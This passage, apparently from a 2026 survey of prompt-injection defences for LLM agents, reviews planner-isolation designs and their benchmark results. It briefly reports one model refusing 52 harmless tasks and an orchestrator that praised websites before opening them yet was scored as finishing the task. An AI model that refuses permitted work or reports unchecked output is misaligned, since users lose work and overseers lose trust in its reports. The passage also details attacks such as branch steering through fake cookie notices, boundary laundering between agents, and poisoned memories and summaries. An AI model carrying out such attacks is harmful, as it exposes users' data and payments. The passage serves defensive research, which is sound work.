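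- **Repeated text:** one attack makes the agent recommend a particular hotel without changing any of its actions.

Some of these errors occur because the benchmark scores runs by matching text. The only failure recorded for tacit came in a task where the user asked to book one hotel and a planted review praised another. The agent booked the right hotel, but the benchmark recorded a failure because the agent quoted the reviews and its answer therefore contained the other hotel's name. CaMeL's second recorded failure was of the same kind. In the simulated hijacks of TypeGuard with policies on, AgentDojo counted 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no violation.

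The last of the three errors is debatable, because a false recommendation can still mislead the user even though the agent's actions are unchanged.

Utility scores can also be too high. A planner that saw only variables sometimes named the right hotel by guessing. In one banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift without reading the transaction descriptions, and picked the only payment dated 1 January. In another, the agent was supposed to do nothing because the details of a bill were missing, so an agent that couldn't read the bill passed automatically.

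Results from different papers are hard to combine. For GPT-4o with no defence, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 57.7%, while Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks, at most 24% of AgentDojo's pairs. CaMeL's overall utility is 53.6% in its designers' figures and 29.9% in *SecureClaw*. Comparisons within one paper, on the same models and attacks, are more reliable.

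### Running costs

Few of these tests report all the resources each design needs to run. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for efficiency. Its planner sends the quarantined model one question at a time, each question adds a turn, and the program runs one tool call at a time. The researchers suggest combining questions and running some calls in parallel.

The extra work isn't always large. Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with a centralized agent on WASP, a benchmark of simple browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. With GPT-4o, Prudentia took 6.1 turns on GitLab and 8.5 on Reddit, compared with 5.5 and 8.6 for the centralized agent. These tasks never require the planner to read untrusted text, so they are the easiest case for separation.

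An agent that revises its plan as it reads needs more model calls than one that plans once. TypeGuard took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because of these extra calls. Fixing code that failed the type check took only 3.4% of TypeGuard's running time. tacit's compiler checks a typical piece of code in under a second. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the code had to be rewritten, depending on the model and task type.

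An agent that writes code can also cost less to run than an ordinary tool-calling agent. When Zhou and colleagues had agents compile bibliographies with Claude Sonnet 5, the tool-calling agent used about 4 times as many model calls as TypeGuard, 2.5 times as many output tokens and 65 times as many input tokens. It also got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while TypeGuard made no such errors in 925 citations.

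## Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent sees

AgentDojo gives agents named tools that return data in a known format, so a planner can usually work out in advance which calls a task needs. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has to take a screenshot, click or type, and look again, because a cookie notice, a login page or a leftover window can change the next step. A planner that never sees the screen has to write instructions for all of these possibilities.

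Policies are also harder to write. A call to `send_email` includes a recipient that ordinary code can check, but `click(x, y)` contains only coordinates. If an agent sends Bob his document through a webmail page, a click at the same coordinates could send the message, delete it or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen.

Writing code is also hard to plan in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that each patch to a faulty program changes what fails next, so a debugging agent can hardly write a detailed plan before it starts. The paper also argues that policies have to change during such work. It criticises a fixed CaMeL rule that lets the agent pay only recipients named in the user's request, because the rule blocks legitimate payments to anyone else and planted text could still raise the amount.

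### CaMeL-NOVA: a full plan for an unseen screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to screens in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. They left out CaMeL's policies because clicks give a policy so little to check. The planner writes a complete program before the agent looks at anything, and the program repeats three steps:

1. **Observe:** a quarantined model that can read images describes the screen or lists the elements on the page.
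2. **Verify:** a quarantined model compares that description with a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible". It answers OK, fail or unknown, and the interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
3. **Act:** the quarantined model finds the coordinates of the button named in the plan, and the interpreter clicks there. The program then checks whether the screen changed.

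In one task, the user asks the agent to browse "the natural products database". The plan has separate branches for a browser showing a website, a browser showing an empty search page, and a desktop with no browser open. The agent actually starts on drugs.com, where the right page is several menus down. Planners tended to leave the site and search the web for another database, so the researchers added general advice on exploring websites to the planner's standing instructions. They also added routines for cookie notices and failed clicks, which come up in almost every browser task.

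The resulting plans are much larger than those for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, without NOVA's method | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The fallbacks are useful. Given three attempts at each of the same 60 tasks, the agent solved 11 without NOVA's method and 35 with it.

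### OSWorld results

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Thirty count as successes by default, so an agent has to solve the other 339. Foerster and colleagues first ran three ordinary agents once on each task, with a limit of 15 steps. They then tested CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks each agent had solved, using the same model to read the screen.

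They report *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* independent attempts. This is an upper bound on the success rate a user would get, because it assumes someone can pick out the successful attempt. A user who runs the agent once gets the pass@1 rate.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks solved by the ordinary agent | Of those, solved by CaMeL-NOVA, pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
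| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

Foerster and colleagues' claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the last cell, where the isolated agent had five attempts at tasks that Claude solved in one. With one attempt each, the figure is 28%. The step limit also lowered Claude's score, which was 37.7% on the whole benchmark compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps. On the other hand, the comparison excludes tasks that CaMeL-NOVA could solve and the ordinary agent could not.

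The reported gain of up to 19% for small models has a similar weakness. Across all 339 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS solved 77 in three attempts, while UI-TARS alone solved 60 in one. Adding the 30 automatic successes to both gives success rates of 29.0% and 24.4%, a relative gain of 19%. With one attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 tasks, fewer than UI-TARS alone.

The choice of planner mattered more than which model read the screen. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, using OpenCUA or Claude to read the screen instead changed the pass@5 rate by about three points. On 17 of those tasks, GPT-5 as planner solved 12 and Grok-4 solved 10, while seven other planners each solved four to six. Weaker planners left out fallbacks, and some wrote almost the same plan each time, so extra attempts rarely helped.

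Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time. They let the planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen, but limited how often it could query the same variable so that it couldn't reconstruct hidden text bit by bit. The adapted FIDES solved 40 of the 60 tasks in five attempts, about as many as CaMeL-NOVA, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent because its planner had to reread the history at every step. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

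### Branch steering

An attacker can't add a step to a CaMeL-NOVA plan, but can make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan by deceiving the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. For example, most browser plans include a step that dismisses cookie notices. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the agent may click on it and end up on the attacker's website. The false hotel rating that triggers a booking works the same way, but a plan for operating a screen has many more branches to exploit.

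The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. The attacker may need only one false observation to send the agent to another website. To divert a payment, the user must already have asked for one, and the attacker must deceive the agent consistently at two or more steps. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.

Foerster and colleagues tested two defences. The first has another model compare the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, which can reveal that a button is part of an advertisement. The second adds an independent model that checks the screenshot.

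| Defence | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged, over five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Added check by a second model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced a different version of the fake cookie notice. Genuine cookie notices caused nearly all the false alarms. A separate attack, which altered the pixels of an advertisement, got past both defences. Running both checks raised token use to 6.57 times that of the ordinary agent.

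### Limits on what each branch may do

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second opinion with rules that ordinary code enforces. In its system, COBRA, the planner writes a branching program and then lists what each branch may do, including which websites it may contact and which values it may send. These permissions expire when execution leaves the branch.

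Clicks are ambiguous, so COBRA checks the web request that a click produces. For example, if the user asks for a comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, the plan allows the request that posts a comment. If planted text leads the agent to add an access key to a repository instead, the resulting request doesn't match the plan, and COBRA blocks it.

The group also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks for testing these attacks. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a planner and quarantined model without the extra rules. Separation therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks. Both agents used UI-TARS to read the screen, though, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. COBRA blocked all the attacks and kept 97% of the utility of the version without rules. But STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful when an action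 breaks the constraints in force, so the result is stronger evidence that COBRA enforces its rules than that those rules cover every harm.

COBRA was tested on injection attacks from the browser benchmark WASP. With only a list of permitted websites, it blocked the five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the same site. With an approved description of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post, which no rule about requests could catch.

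Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by crawling a site, and its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks. COBRA also can't check a price that appears on the screen but not in the request. Nor can it check actions that don't use the web or an approved tool, such as a desktop program writing to a file.

### Benchmarks in which the plan has to change

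*AgentDyn* tests whether defences still work when an agent has to revise its plan partway through a task. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and average 7.1 steps. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the user must log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring this kind of planning.

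The results in the table are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, because it is itself a trained model. DRIFT writes a plan and constraints at the start and uses a validator to check later departures from them.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
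| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing the tools in advance fails because the agent later needs tools that seemed irrelevant at the start. Progent has trouble assigning permissions across a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulate until it blocks nearly everything useful. DRIFT does better, completing 30% to 37% of tasks with the three commercial models tested.

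CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models, though this result may exaggerate the limits of planning in advance. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each setting. They also classify 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user and only 12 as leaving the actions open. Agents in the AgentDyn tests also had instructions to finish without asking for confirmation, so a design gets no credit for referring a doubtful step to the user.

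Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, which supports keeping one model in charge and training it to resist attacks. But AgentDyn used a fixed attack text, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against the same model.

A later system, *Kairos* (2026), enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the system it acts on. Its attack success rate on AgentDyn was 1.7%. Without attacks, it completed 51.7% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

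The same trade-off between blocking too much and too little appears in coding agents. *AgentBouncer* (2026) compares defences on 85 software repair tasks. One defence made 71.6% of harmless tool calls fail, and the agent solved only one task. Another defence, DRIFT, let through every attack planted in the agent's working environment.

### Changing the plan without reading the data

A planner that can revise its plan needs information about what went wrong, and an attacker may be able to write that information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares an agent that finds new instructions with a browser that loads new code while a page is running. Browsers restrict where scripts may come from and confine embedded content to sandboxes, but agents have no established equivalent of these protections.

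*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent whose planner can see restricted error messages. The planner writes a program and tests it against simulated responses, then a separate process runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the planner can use the error message, for example that "category" is an invalid search filter, to rewrite the program up to three times. The messages may contain only text generated by the site's trusted code, never reviews, usernames or other content from the site. The developer has to ensure this for every operation, because an error that repeated an attacker's text would expose the planner to it.

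Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. An ordinary agent with the same site functions and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, no attack led Baya to take a step towards the attacker's goal, while the ordinary agents did so in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases. However, no configuration achieved the attacker's goal more than 5.6% of the time.

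Baya's planner does well partly because it has a handwritten catalogue of functions for each website, including many that the site's own programming interface lacked. The forum's interface had only 16 operations, enough for a third of the forum tasks. Baya takes 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with the same functions, and costs about twice as much. It doesn't try to stop attacks that corrupt values or attacks that influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

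*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the error text altogether. Its planner assigns steps to several agents, any of which might be malicious. An agent that can't finish a step chooses from a fixed list of failure conditions, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The planner can then use only seven kinds of repair. It can rerun a step, reword it, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add a step, remove one, or change which results a step receives. Ordinary code checks the new plan against the task's policy before anything runs.

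To test this, Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work, such as a build in which fixing one error exposes the next. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defence, and ControlValve, which sets rules before the work begins about which agents may act. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| System | What the planner learns from the agents | Tasks completed | Attack success |
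|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Everything they return | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| ControlValve | Everything they return | 54.3% | 30.2% |
| Kaer, with free-text failure reports | An explanation of each failure | 74.3% | 24.3% |
| Kaer | Failure conditions from the fixed list | 64.3% | 7.7% |

The last two rows differ only in how agents report failures. Letting the planner read an explanation of the failure raised utility by ten points and tripled the number of successful attacks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it doubled the number of successful attacks and did not raise utility. Kaer's planner makes no repairs when an agent wrongly reports success, and most of the remaining attacks exploited this.

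A centralized agent can use a looser form of planning. In *ActGuard* (2026), when the model chooses an action, it also predicts which tools would be plausible next, before it sees the result. An audit then compares the next call with that prediction. The audit uses the prediction as a reference rather than a strict list, so the agent can still change course. A newly read injection can't influence the prediction for the next call, but it can influence later predictions because the text is now in the model's conversation.

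### Will stronger planners close the gap?

Foerster and colleagues argue that computer tasks depend less on live observation than they appear to, and that better planners will recover more of the lost utility. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena that supports the first point. The analysis found that a program could fix the operations for every task in advance if it had complete interfaces to the sites, and that 81% of tasks needed no model to interpret the data.

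Zingrillo and colleagues gave both designs five attempts, which makes their results a fairer test of the second point than the original OSWorld figures. They used 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that adds direct tools for some applications.

| Models | Centralized agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenCUA-32B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 30.7% | 33.2% |
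| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The small models gain because a much stronger model plans for them. That is a reason to pair models this way, but not evidence that isolation itself helps. When one model fills both roles, isolation reduces the number of tasks it completes. Sonnet 5 completed about three quarters as many tasks under COBRA as it did alone, and Kimi about three fifths. The effect varies by application. Under COBRA, Sonnet 5 completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, down from 35 alone, but 18 of 23 tasks in the code editor VS Code, up from 14.

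More planning can recover some of the loss. COBRA can generate five plans and merge them into one program that keeps their different routes as fallbacks. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105. It cost an average of $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for standard planning with retries.

Better planning can't supply facts that the planner isn't allowed to see. In Mallick and colleagues' tests, switching from GPT-5.6 Terra to Sol raised Magentic-One's completion rate from 78.6% to 91.4%, but Kaer's stayed at about 65%. Kaer solved the same eight tasks with both models. Most of the other tasks depended on details found during the work, such as which web page held a revenue figure.

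Chow and colleagues accept that a centralized agent is still better for exploratory tasks, for websites that change often, and for work across many sites that nobody has prepared in advance. They suggest returning control to the user when Baya's program can't handle a new requirement. The user can then read what the agent found and write a new request.

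## Separation across several agents and several requests

The guarantees so far cover one agent carrying out one request. Developers often divide work among several agents, with an *orchestrator* that receives the user's request and calls specialised agents as tools. Agents also carry memories and summaries from one request to the next. In both cases a model reads text that another model wrote, and the program has to determine whether that text is an instruction or data.

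### How data becomes an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2, each running CaMeL separately with no policies. The orchestrator could call a database agent, which queries an SQL database, and a notification agent, which sends emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

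In simplified form, the orchestrator's planner wrote this program before any agent read the database:

```python
info = database_agent("Get all applicant records")
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarize these", info)
notification_agent(f"Send this to Julie on Slack: {summary}")
```

The first two lines are safe, because neither agent's planner sees the records. But the planted instruction can survive in the summary.

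The third line breaks the protection by inserting the summary into the text for the notification agent, which treats whatever its caller sends as a request from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore reads the attacker's instruction as trusted input. Without the injection, the planner wrote a program that sent one Slack message, but the injection made it add a call that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

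Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Each agent followed a plan based on input it had reason to trust, but the system as a whole lost control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's interpreter had tracked where the summary came from, but no rule stopped the program from using it in a request to another agent.

Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system with a public table of employee data and a private one containing social security numbers. The attacker plants text in the public table. When a user with access to both tables asks an ordinary question, the text makes the database agent fetch the private numbers and then leads the orchestrator to have them emailed out. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in each agent, the attack failed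 in all five trials because the database agent's plan never included a query to the private table. In the job applicant case, by contrast, the user's own request had already fetched everything the attacker wanted, so the attacker only needed to hijack the next agent.

### When separate guarantees combine

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that guarantees for individual agents rarely extend to a system that combines them. They assume that the agents form a tree, so each agent has only one caller, and that at least one tool returns untrusted data. They also assume that someone can ask any agent to run a tool and return the result, or to pass one tool's result to another, where other agents count as tools. Under these assumptions, every system with more than one agent loses control-flow integrity for some request.

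The proof starts from the agent that has the untrusted tool and considers two cases:

- **It can call another agent.** Some request will make it run the tool and include the result in its instructions to that agent.
- **Another agent calls it.** Some request will make the caller ask for the tool's result, then include that result in a second request to the same agent.

A system that handles untrusted data needs something to keep tool results out of the instructions that agents give each other. Otherwise, a planner reads untrusted text as an instruction. The proof shows that a dangerous request exists, though users may rarely make one.

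### Multi-CaMeL's two channels

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, replaces the single text argument with two:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads `message` but not the contents of `variables`. Its program can fetch the summary at run time and pass it to the Slack tool. The interpreter ensures that the message doesn't depend on any tool's output and that values in `variables` keep their capabilities when they pass to another agent.

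The first rule restores control-flow integrity by having every planner work only from trusted text. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's plan therefore gives one large plan that untrusted data can't extend. Branch steering is still possible, because a tool result can determine which of two prepared messages an agent sends.

The second rule lets policies work across agents. If one agent reads the meeting notes and another sends Bob his document, a policy on the second agent's email tool can still detect that the address came from the notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test policies like this.

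### Nine attacks and a larger loss of utility

To test the protocol, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four agents under an orchestrator. The workspace tools, for example, go to separate email, calendar and file agents. Without CaMeL, average utility was 67.7% before the division and 67.6% after. The table gives percentages from 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks per configuration.

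| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Each agent alone | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Each agent alone | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
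| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, five against GPT-4.1 and four against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The confidence intervals overlap, so the counts alone are weak evidence that multi-CaMeL is safer. The better evidence is that all of these attacks involved boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL's first rule forbids. In one, the user wanted to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted Dora's whole page into its request to the Slack agent, which obeyed an instruction on the page and sent Alice a malicious link.

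The 0.2% is also a poor estimate of the danger. The attack texts come from AgentDojo, whose designers wrote them for a single agent. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could write text meant to be kept in a summary and addressed to the agent that reads it next.

The loss of utility is much larger than the measured gain in security. Protecting each agent separately lowered average utility by about 24 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 9. GPT-5.5 lost 21 points in total, although none of these attacks had succeeded against it without CaMeL. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% under either form of protection.

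The scores may also overstate multi-CaMeL's performance. In its run of the website task, the orchestrator wrote praise for both sites' design and content into its program before any agent had opened either site. The researchers present this run as a completed task.

They also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. They removed 29 tasks that lacked the necessary data, leaving 112.

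| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent alone | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Here multi-CaMeL lost only 3.2 points more on average than separate protection. Most failures under both came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator had already written its program, so it continued without detecting the substitution.

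Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only to trees of agents. Agents that share a message queue or call each other in a loop would need further rules. An agent that keeps a history of earlier calls would also need them, because that history may contain untrusted text that its planner would then read.

### Attacks stored in memory

A single agent with long-term memory has the same problem. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for an attacker's text to enter that memory. The text can tell the agent to remember something, or it can look like the kind of fact the agent has standing instructions to save. It can also end up in a summary of a long conversation, or in a reusable procedure that the agent writes after finishing a task. The agent later treats the stored text as its own knowledge, and current systems have no robust way to track where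 an entry came from. The attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average against two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Defences that look for planted instructions missed attacks that contained only false facts.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such attacks last. They linked AgentDojo tasks into sequences of separate sessions that shared a memory, and planted text in one tool result in the first session. They also had a language model optimise the text for each memory system. The table shows the percentage of runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna pursued the attacker's goal in the first session, and in at least one later session.

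| Memory system | Original text: first session | Later session | Optimised text: first session | Later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 23.1 | 24.7 | 4.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 24.2 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 9.7 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 23.1 | 38.7 | 24.7 | 66.7 |

With Graphiti, the optimised attack took effect immediately in 4% of runs but reached a later session in 30%. A benchmark that resets the agent after each task would miss most of those attacks.

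### Summaries that look like the user's words

Even within one long session, a program may replace the earlier conversation with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both programs inserted every summary as a user message.

This undermines defences such as Progent that derive permissions from the user's request. In one example, the user asks about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't require one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy, which Progent derives from the summary, allows it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, whereas Progent's own integrations write one per session.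 But when Progent kept the first policy, the agent finished only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when it wrote a new policy for each request.

A better summary can't fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the chance that the policy accepts a value, such as an account number, when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and *p*_A the chance when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, with nothing else to identify the writer, then

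*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could distinguish the two kinds of text. If the attacker imitates a genuine record perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system accepts forged values exactly as often as real ones. In their summaries, leading models flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged a false account number written as ordinary data. In one test, the user had already given the landlord's account, a planted notice gave a different one, and the user then asked to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

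Fei and colleagues therefore give the two components different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the policy receives only the user's messages, which the program marks with a cryptographic tag on arrival and copies unchanged. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows nothing. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't influence its permissions. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attacker's action succeeded. But when the user leaves a detail to a document, as with Bob's address, the system still has to verify the document's source.

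### SPA: stored results keep their labels

SPA applies the compartmentalized design to an agent's memory. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to get an invoice from Acme and save the details, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. The invoice contains a planted instruction and the attacker's account number. The instruction can change the plan if Tuesday's planner reads the invoice, and the payment can go to the attacker even if the planner never reads it.

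SPA stores each result in three parts:

| Part | Contents for the invoice | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Its format, its meaning, why the agent fetched it, and which request produced it | Tuesday's planner |
| Value | The invoice itself | The program that runs the plan |
| Label | Untrusted, with its confidentiality level | The verifier |

Monday's planner writes the explanatory notes before the agent opens the invoice, so the attacker can't influence them. Tuesday's planner uses the description to recognise the invoice and adds a `retrieve` step to its plan. If λ(*v*) is the stored label and *pc* is the label for the circumstances in which the step runs, the retrieved value *x* gets the label

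λ(*x*) = λ(*v*) ⊔ *pc*.

The account number is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday. If payments require trusted input, the verifier rejects the plan before anything runs. It would also reject a payment to Acme's real account, because SPA has no way to endorse untrusted data as trusted. SPA calls its planner only once per request and never shows it an error. This avoids the leak from CaMeL's retries, but a rejected plan ends the request.

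To test memory, *SPA* splits each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks into two to five successive requests. All the tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| What later planners see | Flow checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values reduces utility only slightly. When an earlier request had stored something useful, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow checks and 89.9% with them. The flow checks cause most of the utility loss. The two attacks counted as successful in the last row are scoring errors, because SPA had rejected the plans.

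These results don't show how much hiding the stored values improves security. Only about six attacks succeeded when planners could read them, compared with three when they couldn't. *SPA* acknowledges that AgentDojo's attack texts weren't designed to take effect during a later request. The optimised attacks in MemoryDojo would be a harder test, but Yang and colleagues didn't evaluate any defences.

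SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools, in case an attacker has planted instructions there. The planner then works with imaginary tools, which SPA tries to match to real ones. Matching failed in about three quarters of runs.

### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced an action

A trusted or untrusted label treats all outsiders alike, but a company might let Ben update customer records without letting him pay suppliers. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tracks the identities of everyone whose information has reached the agent. It calls this set the *principal context*, where a principal is a user or another agent that can write information. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks permission to perform it.

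Conflux looks up permissions in the organisation's existing access-control system. For a set of principals *X*, it allows the actions

Permitted(*X*) = {*a* : every *u* in *X* may perform *a*}.

If *X* ⊆ *Y*, then Permitted(*Y*) ⊆ Permitted(*X*), so reading more people's text can remove permissions but never add them. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status in Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben are permitted to make it.

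The order of an agent's steps now matters. Suppose one task uses Ava's document for an action only Ava may take, and another uses Ben's document for an action only Ben may take. An agent that reads both documents first can take neither action. It can take both if it completes each task in its own branch, so that neither action depends on the other person's document. No ordering helps if a single action needs both documents.

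Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents privilege escalation, provided that every action passes through the check, the check uses current permissions, and the system records everyone who influenced the action. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the record omits the attacker, much as in boundary laundering. An attacker who controls a message gateway could also influence the agent without writing anything, by holding back one person's messages.

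The researchers compared three ways of recording influence in 351 small symbolic scenarios, without using a language model. The task could be done safely in 208 of them, and 48 contained an action that the rule should block but a check on the requester alone would allow.

| Whose permission the check requires | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The person making the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
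| Everyone who might have contributed | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Accurate records therefore prevent the 35 unnecessary refusals caused by guessing who contributed. The scenarios don't show how often a real agent would finish its work, and the AgentDojo runs in *Conflux* only read data, so they don't test whether the rule stops harmful actions.

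A permitted action can also have unsafe details. If the attacker is a colleague who is allowed to pay suppliers, Conflux's central rule would accept a payment to an account the attacker chose, unless a separate policy on arguments blocked it. The theorem doesn't cover agents that delegate work to one another, or messages such as the email to Bob, which Conflux leaves to separate checks on visibility and consent.

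## Products that use the separation, and the work it leaves to people

By December 2026, Microsoft had released the full separation, with labels and policies, as an experimental option for developers. Users' default protections mostly keep one model in control and filter what it reads or check what it does.

| Product | What the maker has added | Status |
|---|---|---|
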